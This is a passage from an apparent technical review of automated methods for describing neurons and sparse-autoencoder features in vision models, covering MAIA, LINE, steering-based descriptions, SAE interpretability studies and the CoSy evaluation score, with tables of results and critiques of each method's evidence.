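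Another limitation of the test is that all 42 prompts come from the descriptions being compared, so if every description omits something that activates the neuron, the test images probably won't include it either.

To show what the experiments contribute, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA with some of its tools removed on the neurons that the experts had described. One version had only the top images from ImageNet, and another had only generated images.

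| Network | Top images only | Generated images only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 |

In DINO and CLIP, generating images helped more than looking at top-activating photographs. In the reported results, the full set of tools did better on average than either restricted version. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator, raised the scores in ResNet-152 and CLIP but not in DINO. Newer generators would probably help again.

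### Synthetic neurons with known rules

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons. They chose the rule each one follows, so they know its correct description. A synthetic neuron is a program that takes an image and returns an activation and a highlighted region, as a real neuron does in MAIA's experiments. A detector that can search for any named object computes the activation, which is its confidence that the object is present. A segmentation model outlines the object to produce the highlighted region.

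Some of these neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as dogs or cars. The rest are conditional. For example, one responds to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash.

Crowd workers saw the true rule next to two descriptions and chose the one that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and an expert's to MILAN's in 83%. When MAIA's description was paired with an expert's, they preferred MAIA's in 53% of trials. The experts had again described only a quarter of the neurons, so MAIA's small lead over them is weak evidence that it describes neurons better than people do.

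MAIA's win over MILAN is more convincing, because the rules came from MILANNOTATIONS, the collection of human descriptions on which MILAN was trained. However, the published percentages combine all three kinds of neuron, so MAIA could have done well on single concepts and badly on the conditional neurons, which most need experiments.

The synthetic neurons are also simpler than many real ones. They can respond only to things the detector recognizes, which excludes edges and patterns such as the spoke-like arrangement shared by bicycle wheels and flower petals. Formulas and word lists have trouble with the same patterns, so this test doesn't show whether MAIA handles them better.

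### Failed images and early conclusions

An experiment misleads MAIA if the generated picture doesn't show what the prompt described. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often gave an attribute to the wrong object. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. It also handled "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt" better than "remove the bow tie", so MAIA is instructed to phrase edits as replacements.

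Sometimes the pictures are fine but MAIA stops testing too early. In one example, it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any of the ImageNet photographs had. It then returned a description specific to that scene without testing whether something more general would work as well. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that MAIA drew conclusions from small samples and that people still needed to supervise it.

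The instructions may contribute to the problem, because they call for a change of hypothesis only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. A low activation can be just as informative. In the bow tie example, the dog in a sweater did not activate the neuron, which ruled out "dressed-up pets".

### Finding neurons that rely on the background

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to improve a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of four dog breeds, each paired with a particular background. Its accuracy was 73.1% on test images that showed the breeds with different backgrounds. They picked 50 informative neurons with a statistical method that favors small selections. MAIA then ran experiments on each neuron and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to one breed whatever the background.

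| Neurons used by a new final classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, at random | 70.5% |
| 22 picked by the statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 picked by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 picked by the statistical method, using images without the misleading link | 86.5% |

MAIA's selection came close to the last row without using any images that broke the link between breed and background. This is some of the best evidence for the experiments because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a description. The conditions were favorable, though. The instructions listed the breeds and backgrounds, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made all the images in the dataset. MAIA generated its test images with the next version of the same model, so they probably resembled the training data more closely than they would for a network trained on photographs.

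### Later versions of the agent

Newer agents keep MAIA's loop but change the model and the programming interface. SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can also reuse variables from earlier experiments, whereas each of MAIA's programs had to fit inside a single function.

Lopez Camuñas, Li and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA based on open-source models, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs MAIA's loop with multimodal models on local computers to label sparse autoencoder features. To suit these models, it uses shorter instructions and recommends only one to three prompts or edits per program. It tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. A related loop for language-model features also improved on explanations written in a single pass, according to *Automated interpretability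 and feature discovery in language models with agents*.

### LINE's scoreboard

*LINE*, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, replaces the agent's free choice of experiments with a fixed procedure. Its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, never sees an image. It sees only a scoreboard of concepts and how strongly each activates the neuron. The procedure works as follows:

1. Measure the neuron's average activation on 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones on the scoreboard, and score them again on generated images.
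2. Have Llama propose a new concept of one to three words that relates to the highest-scoring entries.
3. Generate five images of it with Stable Diffusion XL, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Add the concept to the scoreboard with its score, the neuron's mean activation on the five images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds. Then have Llama summarize the top three concepts in one phrase, and score that phrase in the same way.

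The label is the entry with the highest score, whether it was a seed from step 1, a proposal or the summary. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose mean activation instead of AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum of 1 and then can't distinguish a good concept from a better one.

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Neuron 1255 is in the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The search began with ten seeds. The five with the highest scores were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62), "parallel bars" (0.35) and "leonberg", a dog breed (0.27). The other five included "pier" and "chocolate sauce".

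| Round | Proposal | Score | Llama's reason, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 | The top concepts are sports equipment |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 | The objects have flat surfaces and straight edges |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 | The common thread is the use of weights |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 | Heavy objects often have a long handle or bar |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 | Dumbbells and barbells have weights on an axis |
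| 6 | iron | 0.23 | Dumbbells and barbells are made of iron |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 | The objects are heavy, long and straight |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 | It is common weightlifting equipment |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 | The objects are long and thin |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 | Weightlifting involves lifting a long object |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 | Weightlifting and pool both involve a table |

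In round 3, the search found a concept that activates the neuron more strongly than the seeds do. "Weightlifting" scored two thirds higher than the best seed, and no later round improved on it. Three of the ten rounds tested concepts that were already on the scoreboard. Llama was probably able to repeat the seeds because the list of forbidden concepts contains only its own earlier proposals.

The reasons are also unreliable. Pool tables don't involve weights, and weightlifting doesn't involve a table. A reader who saw only the explanation for "table-based exercise" might accept that label, but it scores 0.66, less than half the score of "weightlifting".

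"Weightlifting" also doesn't explain why pictures of pool tables activate the neuron more than pictures of dumbbells. The network classifies scenes, so the neuron may respond to the kind of room in which people exercise or play games. Pictures of weightlifting probably show a gym, while a picture of a dumbbell may show only the dumbbell. Images of an empty gym and of weightlifting on a beach would test this, but LINE doesn't run such controlled comparisons. Zaigrajew and colleagues note a different limitation, that the search concentrated on weightlifting and neglected other features the neuron may respond to.

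### How much the search adds

Across the networks tested, the language model, Llama, supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons on average. For the other 75%, the winning label was one of the ImageNet class names used as seeds. When the researchers cut the list of seeds to a tenth of its size, Llama supplied up to 58% of the labels, which partly made up for the missing words.

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured what the search contributes by comparing the full method with a version that only keeps the best seed, using two tests. In the first, they generated images of the label with Stable Diffusion XL and used AUC to measure how well the neuron's activations separate these images from ordinary photographs. In the second, they measured the correlation, over real photographs, between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's score for the label.

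| Version of LINE | AUC with generated images | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Best seed only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Full search, using another generator (FLUX) | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| Full search, using Stable Diffusion XL | 0.95 | 0.047 |

The search improves the first score, but part of that gain disappears when LINE and the test use different image generators. On photographs, the search makes almost no difference on average, and in three of the six networks the best seed had the higher correlation. Most labels stayed the same, so the average understates the effect on the neurons whose labels changed. Still, a concept that activates the neuron more strongly in generated images is often no better at predicting its response to photographs. The researchers attribute this to LINE's score, which rewards high activation rather than correlation.

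A separate test doubled the search from 10 rounds to 20 for neurons from two networks. Scores rose quickly until round 5 or 6, more slowly until round 15, and barely after that. The summary step supplied about 4% of the final labels. Ten rounds is a reasonable compromise, especially since generating the images takes 88% of the computing time.

### Removing the object from a photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested labels by removing the named object from photographs and measuring the neuron's response again. They used Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits images according to written instructions. Removing the volcano reduced the "volcano" neuron's activation almost to zero, and removing the train had the same effect on the "steam train" neuron. A neuron labelled "barometer" also responded less when its object was removed.

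Editing a real photograph is a better test than generating another image because the starting point is real and most of the scene should stay the same. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the picture. For neuron 489, one of six edits increased the activation. The edited image could also differ in resolution from the original, which alone sometimes lowered the activation.

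A fall in activation therefore doesn't always confirm the label. Using the same editor to remove a different object from each photograph would show how much of the fall comes from editing alone. The researchers recommend checking the edited images by hand. They ran the test on neurons whose labels already seemed to fit well.

### When the seeds or the generator fail

LINE can fail to find the right concept if none of its seeds are close. One feature in a network trained on ImageNet responds to something like graduation clothing, but none of the seeds were related to that. The search eventually returned "graduation attire", but its images activated the feature less than those from DiffExplainer, which optimizes images using the network's gradients. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that LINE didn't really find this feature, which is also hard to describe in words.

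The image generator is another weak point. "Weighted axis" scored only 0.16 for neuron 1255, but the generator couldn't draw one reliably, and the requested lighting and camera angle influenced the images more than the concept did. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the neuron responds to weights on a bar. LINE keeps the images, so a person can spot such failures, but Llama receives only the low score and moves on to another concept. The researchers expect this to be a serious problem with medical and satellite images, which general-purpose models may not interpret or generate well.

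### Testing descriptions of monkey neurons

*Letting the neural code speak* applies a similar test to neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex. V1 is an early area whose neurons respond mainly to edges and fine patterns. V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to combinations of shape, color and texture. Lad, Franke and colleagues predicted responses to the generated pictures using "digital twins", neural networks fitted to recordings from 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They didn't show the pictures to monkeys.

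Gemini writes each description once and doesn't revise it after the test, though the study calls its procedure a closed loop. It works from detailed captions of the photographs, not the photographs themselves. After Imagen 4.0 generates the new pictures, a search rotates, scales and shifts each one to find the arrangement with the most extreme predicted response.

The table shows how many neurons had at least one picture that passed. Random images went through the same search. The tests for weak responses include only neurons that are active often enough for a drop to be meaningful.

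| Area and test | Pictures from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, stronger than 95% of natural images | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, stronger than 99% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, weaker than 95% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, stronger than 95% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, weaker than 95% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The differences are large, but the two columns may not be comparable. By definition, about 5% of natural images exceed the 95th percentile, so the best of ten random images would exceed it about 40% of the time. The random column's rate of 8.8% suggests that it doesn't use the best of several images, although the first column does. Comparing the best of equal numbers of images would give a fairer measure of what the descriptions contribute.

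The descriptions were poor at specifying a pattern's position, size and angle, which is why the method needs the search. They also often left out what suppresses a V1 neuron. For one V4 neuron, the description correctly included an eye-like shape, but the generated pictures didn't reflect that the neuron responds to this shape on backgrounds of any color.

Lad and colleagues also checked whether neurons that respond similarly to their original images still do so with the generated ones. They calculated the similarity between every pair of neurons for each set of images, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, so the descriptions lose much of the detail that distinguishes one neuron from another, especially in V1.

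The method rediscovered the known preference of V1 neurons for edges at particular angles, which the researchers see as a good sign because they built no knowledge of neuroscience into it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they had asked for orientation and scale in the descriptions, and Gemini's training data very likely included material about V1.

### Why the strongest response can be too narrow

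A search for the highest activation favors just one of the things to which a polysemantic neuron responds. Suppose that the description "A or B" makes the generator draw A in a share p of the images and B in the rest. If μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations on the two, the description's score is

p · μ_A + (1 − p) · μ_B ≤ max(μ_A, μ_B).

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the full description never scores higher than its higher-scoring half. The same applies to general and specific words. If a neuron responds to all dogs but slightly more to one breed, the name of that breed will score higher than "dog".

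Choosing the highest-scoring description can also produce one that is too narrow. The invented ski neuron had an activation of 3.2 for skis, 1.8 for a dog and 4.0 for a skier with a dog. If the generator drew skis half the time and dogs the other half, "skis or dogs" would score 2.5, while "skier with a dog" would score 4.0 and be chosen. A reader would then expect the neuron to activate only when both are present, although either is enough.

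*LINE* contains a likely real case of an incomplete label. Neuron 934 in the last block of a ResNet-50 was labeled "weimaraner", a breed of dog, with a score of 3.18. The second entry, "dial telephone", scored 2.71. Both scores are higher than the neuron's activation on 99% of photographs, but the label leaves out telephones. The summary step, which had to combine the top concepts, produced "canine", which scored only 0.87.

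Llama's instructions make this more likely, because every new proposal must relate to the highest-scoring concepts. Once "weightlifting" has the highest score, later proposals are unlikely to include pool tables. MAIA's final description can name several concepts because it doesn't have to maximize a score, but MAIA still has to find them, and a single very strong response can end its search early. The macaque test has the same weakness, since a description of one thing that strongly activates a neuron can pass even if it omits everything else that does.

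Keeping several labels is a simple way to improve a description. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's top three concepts into one description, the average correlation on photographs rose from 0.047 to 0.072, a far larger gain than the whole search had produced. They joined the concepts with "and", although "or" would be more accurate for a neuron that responds to each separately. They decided against making this the main version of LINE because the three concepts can be synonyms or make the description too complicated.

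## Reading a description out of the model by steering it

MAIA and LINE change the image and measure how a neuron responds. Steering instead changes an activation inside the vision model to see how this affects the model's output. A language model that reads this output can then describe the effect in words. Like much recent work, the main study of this approach describes the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than neurons.

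### How an SAE produces features

No description method can give a polysemantic neuron a single accurate label. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In that case, each concept is a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons, and each neuron belongs to several patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions from a layer's activations without labels.

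For each image patch, the SAE takes the layer's list of activations, z, and calculates

f(z) = TopK(z·W_enc + b_enc)
ẑ = f(z)·W_dec + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder, which gives every feature an activation. TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's direction, a row of W_dec, and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts to bring ẑ as close as possible to z. Other kinds of SAE replace TopK with a penalty on the total activation.

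The limit on active features matters because there are usually several ways to rebuild the same activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "car" and (0.6, 0.8) for "lamp". A patch with the activations (3, 4) could be rebuilt as 3 × dog + 4 × car or as 5 × lamp. If only one feature may be active, only 5 × lamp works. In this example, the first neuron responds to both dogs and lamps, but each feature stands for one thing.

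In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations of vision models should be understandable, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to change the model's behavior. A feature's direction makes such changes possible, because a researcher can add it to the model's activations and observe the effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA, a language model that processes images through CLIP, in this way. Changing one feature in CLIP could insert a concept into LLaVA's answer or suppress it.

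### Describing a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, turned this kind of intervention into a description method. They used Gemma 3, a multimodal language model from Google whose vision encoder is a version of SigLIP. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of the encoder, with 25 features active per patch. The method then works as follows:

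1. Give Gemma 3 a plain white image.
2. Add the feature's direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at every patch position in that layer.
3. Let the rest of the encoder and the language model run as usual, with a prompt that asks for a one-sentence description of the element highlighted in the image.

The researchers chose α on 500 features. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white ones.

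They compared steering with two other methods. In the first, they showed Gemma 3 the five images with the highest average activation and asked what the images had in common. They either marked the active patches with a green heatmap or masked all the other patches. In the second, they also steered Gemma 3 by adding the feature's direction while it processed the same five images.

Steering alone can describe a feature without a probing dataset. The researchers estimate that describing a feature this way takes about a fifth of the computation needed for five images. But it requires access to the encoder's activations and a language model that can already interpret that encoder's output. It can't directly describe a scene classifier such as the ResNets in earlier studies, whereas CLIP-Dissect can.

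### Steering, top images and both together

For AUC, the researchers compared images generated from the description with random ImageNet photographs. For IoU, they used SAM 2, a segmentation model, to outline whatever the description names in new top-activating images, much as in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. These are the results for the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder.

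| Method | AUC | Mean activation on generated images | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.211 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.198 |
| Both, heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.203 |
| Top images, masks | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.211 |
| Both, masks | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.216 |

Steering alone had the lowest AUC, and the combination did better than top images with either kind of marking. The order was the same in InternVL3, another multimodal model, where the AUCs with heatmaps were 0.655 for steering, 0.775 for top images and 0.833 for the combination. In a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, all three were higher, at 0.773, 0.857 and 0.908. Directions in later layers may be easier for the language model to read because they go through less processing before reaching it.

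In the later layer, steering alone had an IoU of 0.204, higher than the combination's 0.196 with masks and 0.183 with heatmaps. This contradicts Ferrando and colleagues' claim that the combination is best on every measure. The differences are small, though, and AUC separates the methods much more clearly.

Steering can also help identify reliable descriptions. Top-image descriptions tended to have a higher AUC when they were closer in meaning to the steering description of the same feature. The comparison is useful because the two descriptions rely on different evidence, although the same language model writes both.

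### Random directions and larger language models

A language model asked to describe a highlighted element will usually name one, even if the image is blank. Without steering, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described the blank image as white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which wrote the descriptions scored above, described a bird in flight.

To check that the descriptions depend on the feature, the researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 features with two kinds of wrong direction, a random one of the same length and one belonging to a different, randomly chosen feature.

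| Direction added | AUC | Mean activation on generated images | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.204 |
| Random | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.149 |
| Another feature's | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.138 |

Descriptions produced from the wrong directions were useless for predicting the feature's activation, so the prompt and the disturbance alone don't explain the results. The table also shows that IoU is a poor way to distinguish good descriptions from bad ones, since a description of another feature still reached about two thirds of the IoU of the right one.

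These controls cover only steering on a blank image. The combined method scored highest, but the researchers didn't report a test that adds a random direction while Gemma 3 processes the top images. That test would show how much of the improvement comes from the feature's own direction.

Steering descriptions scored better on both AUC and mean activation as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. The encoder stayed the same, so the larger models were better at describing the same features. Ferrando and colleagues expect further gains from future models, but three sizes from one model family are limited evidence for that. The invented bird also shows that a larger model isn't better in every respect.

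The researchers chose the best of the three descriptions for each feature, then discarded any description with an IoU below 0.2 or a mean activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 features that were ever active still had a description. The rest may have no simple meaning, or all three methods may have missed it.

### Animals in front of the background

For one feature, the description from the top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and combining the two methods gave "Flowering tree branch". The feature probably responds to branches, which often appear in photographs of birds. Ferrando and colleagues use the term contextual bias for errors like the mention of a bird in the first description.

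The measurement used the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between their steering and top-image descriptions. Gemma 3 classified each description as "background", "animal" or "other". The table shows how many features had a background description from steering but an animal description from top images.

| Encoder and marking | Top images | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 | 116 |
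| Gemma 3, masks | 23 | 12 |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 | 117 |
| InternVL3, masks | 19 | 13 |

The count for steering itself was zero in every row. The paper reports 47.7% for Gemma 3 with heatmaps, but 125 of 300 is 42%.

The researchers selected the 300 features for a large disagreement, so these numbers don't measure how common the error is among all features. The zero for steering is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers apparently counted errors by treating steering's "background" description as correct, so steering could not have made this error. The IoU scores are better evidence, since background descriptions often matched the active patches well.

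Hiding the inactive patches reduced the count far more than steering did. With Gemma 3, masks lowered it from 125 to 23, whereas adding the feature's direction to the heatmap version lowered it only to 116. The comparison is approximate, since the 300 features may differ between masks and heatmaps. However, the top-image descriptions had a lower AUC with masks than with heatmaps. The surroundings that lead the language model to name a bird may also help it recognize what a small patch shows.

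### What steering shows about a feature

Steering shows how a feature affects the later layers and the language model's answer. This evidence is causal because the researcher changes the feature and keeps the image the same. None of the other description methods provides causal evidence. A description based on top images could be accurate about when a feature is active even if the feature had no effect on the rest of the model.

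But steering doesn't show which images activate the feature, because the encoder's weights determine that and steering uses only the decoder's direction. The encoder and decoder are trained to work together, but they can still differ. Suppose a feature is active only on zebras, but steering with its direction makes the language model write "stripes". A reader would then wrongly expect the feature to respond to a striped shirt. Such differences may partly explain why steering alone has a lower AUC.

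The intervention is also unnatural because few real images would activate a feature equally at every position, and a white image gives the language model no context for the feature. A feature for a small object, such as an eye, might therefore look like a texture when steering spreads it over the whole image.

Steering seems most useful for qualities that are hard to notice in a set of photographs. It produced more descriptions of simple visual patterns than the other methods. One feature was described as "Blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth and indistinctness". Earlier researchers had considered depth features unique to DINOv2, a model trained without text. Ferrando and colleagues present this feature as a counterexample, but call it anecdotal.

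### Are SAE features easier to interpret?

Pach and colleagues make the most direct case for SAE features. They gave each unit a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. The highest score among CLIP's original units was 0.01 in every layer tested. In one kind of SAE with no more features than the layer had units, the highest score ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across layers. Another kind of the same size reached 0.86 in one layer. When people judged which of two sets of top-activating images was more consistent, they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

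Part of this gap comes from the score. An original unit usually activates somewhat on every image, so its score is close to the similarity between random photographs, even if its strongest images all show parrots. The units also come from CLIP's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, or from CLIP's final output. They aren't the MLP neurons that people usually describe in transformers.

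Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested features more directly by checking whether a description predicts their activations. The hypothesis in the title is that a network's activations are sums of nearly independent directions, each with a meaning that people can understand. The test works as follows:

1. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5 caption every square.
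2. Show Gemma the captions and activations for five top-activating images and ask for the common concept.
3. Have Gemma use that concept to predict the activations for the squares of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The researchers ran this test with three kinds of SAE, three vision encoders and three datasets. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setup, shuffling the captions reduced the correlation to about zero, so the captions carry information about the activations. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a feature is hard to interpret, because LLaVA's captions may omit the relevant detail.

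They also checked the procedure against 16 people, who described two features, "branches" and "water", and predicted activations. Gemma's scores on individual images correlated with people's at 0.62, but with only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The test is too small to establish that the score matches human judgment in general.

Most of the usual measures of SAE quality didn't agree with one another or with these prediction scores. SAEs that rebuilt the activations well could still have features that were hard to predict. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can verify that features are interpretable.

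Their comparison with the original units of DINO gives a mixed result. It uses bird photographs and one kind of SAE.

| Layer | Prediction score, SAE | Prediction score, original units | Monosemanticity, SAE | Monosemanticity, original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

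SAE features have better prediction scores than the original units in three layers, but only the final layer allows a reasonable comparison. In the other layers, the researchers had to drop 127 to 181 original units because both the predicted and actual activations were zero throughout. They also tested the 200 most active units of each kind. This may favor the SAE, because those 200 came from 12,288 SAE features but only 384 original units.

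The monosemanticity scores support the opposite conclusion, probably because of how the researchers calculated them. Their formula divides by the number of image pairs rather than by the total weight. A feature that is fully active on one image in a hundred and inactive on the rest can therefore score at most about 0.0001, even if all its images are identical. Pach and colleagues print the same formula but report scores of up to 1.00, which it can't produce for features that are active on only some images. Dividing by the number of pairs may also explain some of the disagreement between the measures.

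The SAE in this comparison was hardly sparse either. About half of its features were active on each patch, whereas Ferrando and colleagues allowed 0.3% to be active. The study therefore gives only weak support for preferring SAE features to the original units, and it isn't strong evidence against SAE features.

Two other studies show that SAE features carry meaning, but don't compare them with neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to study the images that activate a feature most strongly, then click where the feature would be active in a new image. Median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. SigLIP, the type of encoder in Gemma 3, scored 71.4, and a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. So how understandable the features are depends on the vision model as well as the SAE.

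Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, edited bird photographs to change one attribute at a time, for example by replacing a solid belly with a striped one. Features matched to that attribute tended to respond in the right direction in trained SAEs, but hardly at all in untrained ones. The average monosemanticity score barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs, although Pach and colleagues had suggested combining the scores across a layer to assess an SAE's quality.

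Klotz and colleagues also found that a group of up to three features matched an attribute better than the best single feature. This fits a known problem, feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. An accurate description of one of these features may cover only part of the concept. Larger SAEs didn't reliably help, and sometimes their features matched the annotations better but responded less well to the edits.

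None of these studies compares SAE features with MLP neurons, the units that most earlier methods describe, so the advantage of SAE features over neurons remains unproven for vision models. Steering could provide this comparison, because an active MLP neuron also adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. Researchers could steer with neurons and SAE features from the same layer and score both sets of descriptions the same way.

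## Which descriptions can be trusted: tests of the methods and of their scores

Scoring neurons and SAE features in the same way would show which are easier to describe, but only if the score is sound, and many scores in use have serious flaws. In one 2026 comparison of four methods, Describe-and-Dissect came last on one score and second on another, even though both scores were applied to the same descriptions of the same neurons.

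Researchers test descriptions in four main ways.

| Test | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | The description of an output neuron and the name of its class | Few hidden neurons have one correct name |
| Human ratings | The description and the neuron's top-activating images | Ignores all weaker activations |
| Generated images | Activations on images made from the description and on ordinary images | Depends on the image generator |
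| Predicted activations | Real activations and those predicted from the description | Needs a label for every image |

The correct description of an output neuron is the name of its class, so results on these neurons are the hardest to dispute, but success on them is weak evidence that a method works on hidden neurons. For hidden neurons, some studies use a person's description as the correct answer. Oikarinen and colleagues object that a neuron has no single correct description if it is polysemantic or responds to a pattern with no name. Output neurons are more useful for testing the scores themselves, because a good score should be high for the true class name and low for any other.

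### CoSy: generating images from the description

Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy to compare methods on hidden neurons without human raters. It works as follows:

1. Generate 50 images from the description, usually with Stable Diffusion XL and the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description.
2. Show the model these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset it was trained on.
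3. Average each activation map and compare the two sets of activations.

CoSy reports two scores. One is the AUC, here the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (average on generated images − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images.

Suppose the control images have an average activation of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The MAD is 4 if the generated images average 1.2, and 10 if they average 2.4. The AUC could be 1 in both cases.

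### Checks on the generator

Kopf and colleagues generated images of 50 ImageNet classes using five prompts and two generators, then used CLIP to measure how closely the images resembled real photographs. The close-up prompt with Stable Diffusion XL had the highest similarity, at 0.72. Stable Cascade reached 0.69 with the same prompt. Asking for a painting lowered the similarity to 0.64 with both generators, but the wording otherwise made little difference.

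The random seed, which determines the details of each generated image, hardly mattered either. For six output neurons and ten seeds, the average AUC ranged from 0.992 to 1.000.

The most important check compared true and random class names as descriptions of output neurons in four ImageNet classifiers. The true names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the network, and a MAD between 6.5 and 13.1. Random names had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49 and a MAD close to 0.

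CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one, but that is an easy distinction, and all these checks used class names, which mostly refer to things a generator renders well. In practice, a more common problem is a description that is nearly right, such as a breed name for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

CoSy may also be less reliable for general words. The researchers generated images for "ladybug", "pug" and increasingly general words, up to "entity", and found no sign that more general words produced more varied images. If the generator draws much the same animal every time, CoSy tests the word "animal" on only a small part of what the word covers.

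### CoSy's ranking of the methods

The main comparison covered 50 random neurons near the end of each of six networks. The methods generated their descriptions from training images, and the control images came from the validation set. The table shows the average AUC, with the MAD in brackets.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
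| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet-161, Places | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet-50, Places | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

INVERT has the highest AUC in four of the six networks and ties for first in a fifth, but CLIP-Dissect has a higher MAD than INVERT in five of them. Averaged over all six, the AUC is 0.88 for INVERT and 0.89 for CLIP-Dissect. Kopf and colleagues warn that AUC may favor INVERT, which chooses its labels by their AUC on real images.

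MILAN's descriptions did little better than chance. Some, such as "nothing" and "similar patterns", were nearly empty, and an image generator can't draw those. Kopf and colleagues argue that this also counts against the descriptions, because people should be able to understand them. That argument is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", another MILAN description, which anyone can understand. A low score for "white areas" could reflect a problem with the generator.

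FALCON also scored close to chance in a separate test on ResNet-18, but under unfavorable conditions. It normally describes only neurons that pass certain thresholds. Too few did, so the researchers removed the thresholds to test 50 random neurons per layer. On the 27 neurons that met the thresholds, FALCON still scored lower than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

All the methods generally scored lower in earlier layers. Neurons there respond to simple patterns, but the methods tended to name complex objects.

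### One form for every score

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all tests of this kind can be written as a score s(a, c), which compares the neuron's activations, a, with the judge's verdicts on the same images, c. Tests differ in four respects:

- the function that compares the lists
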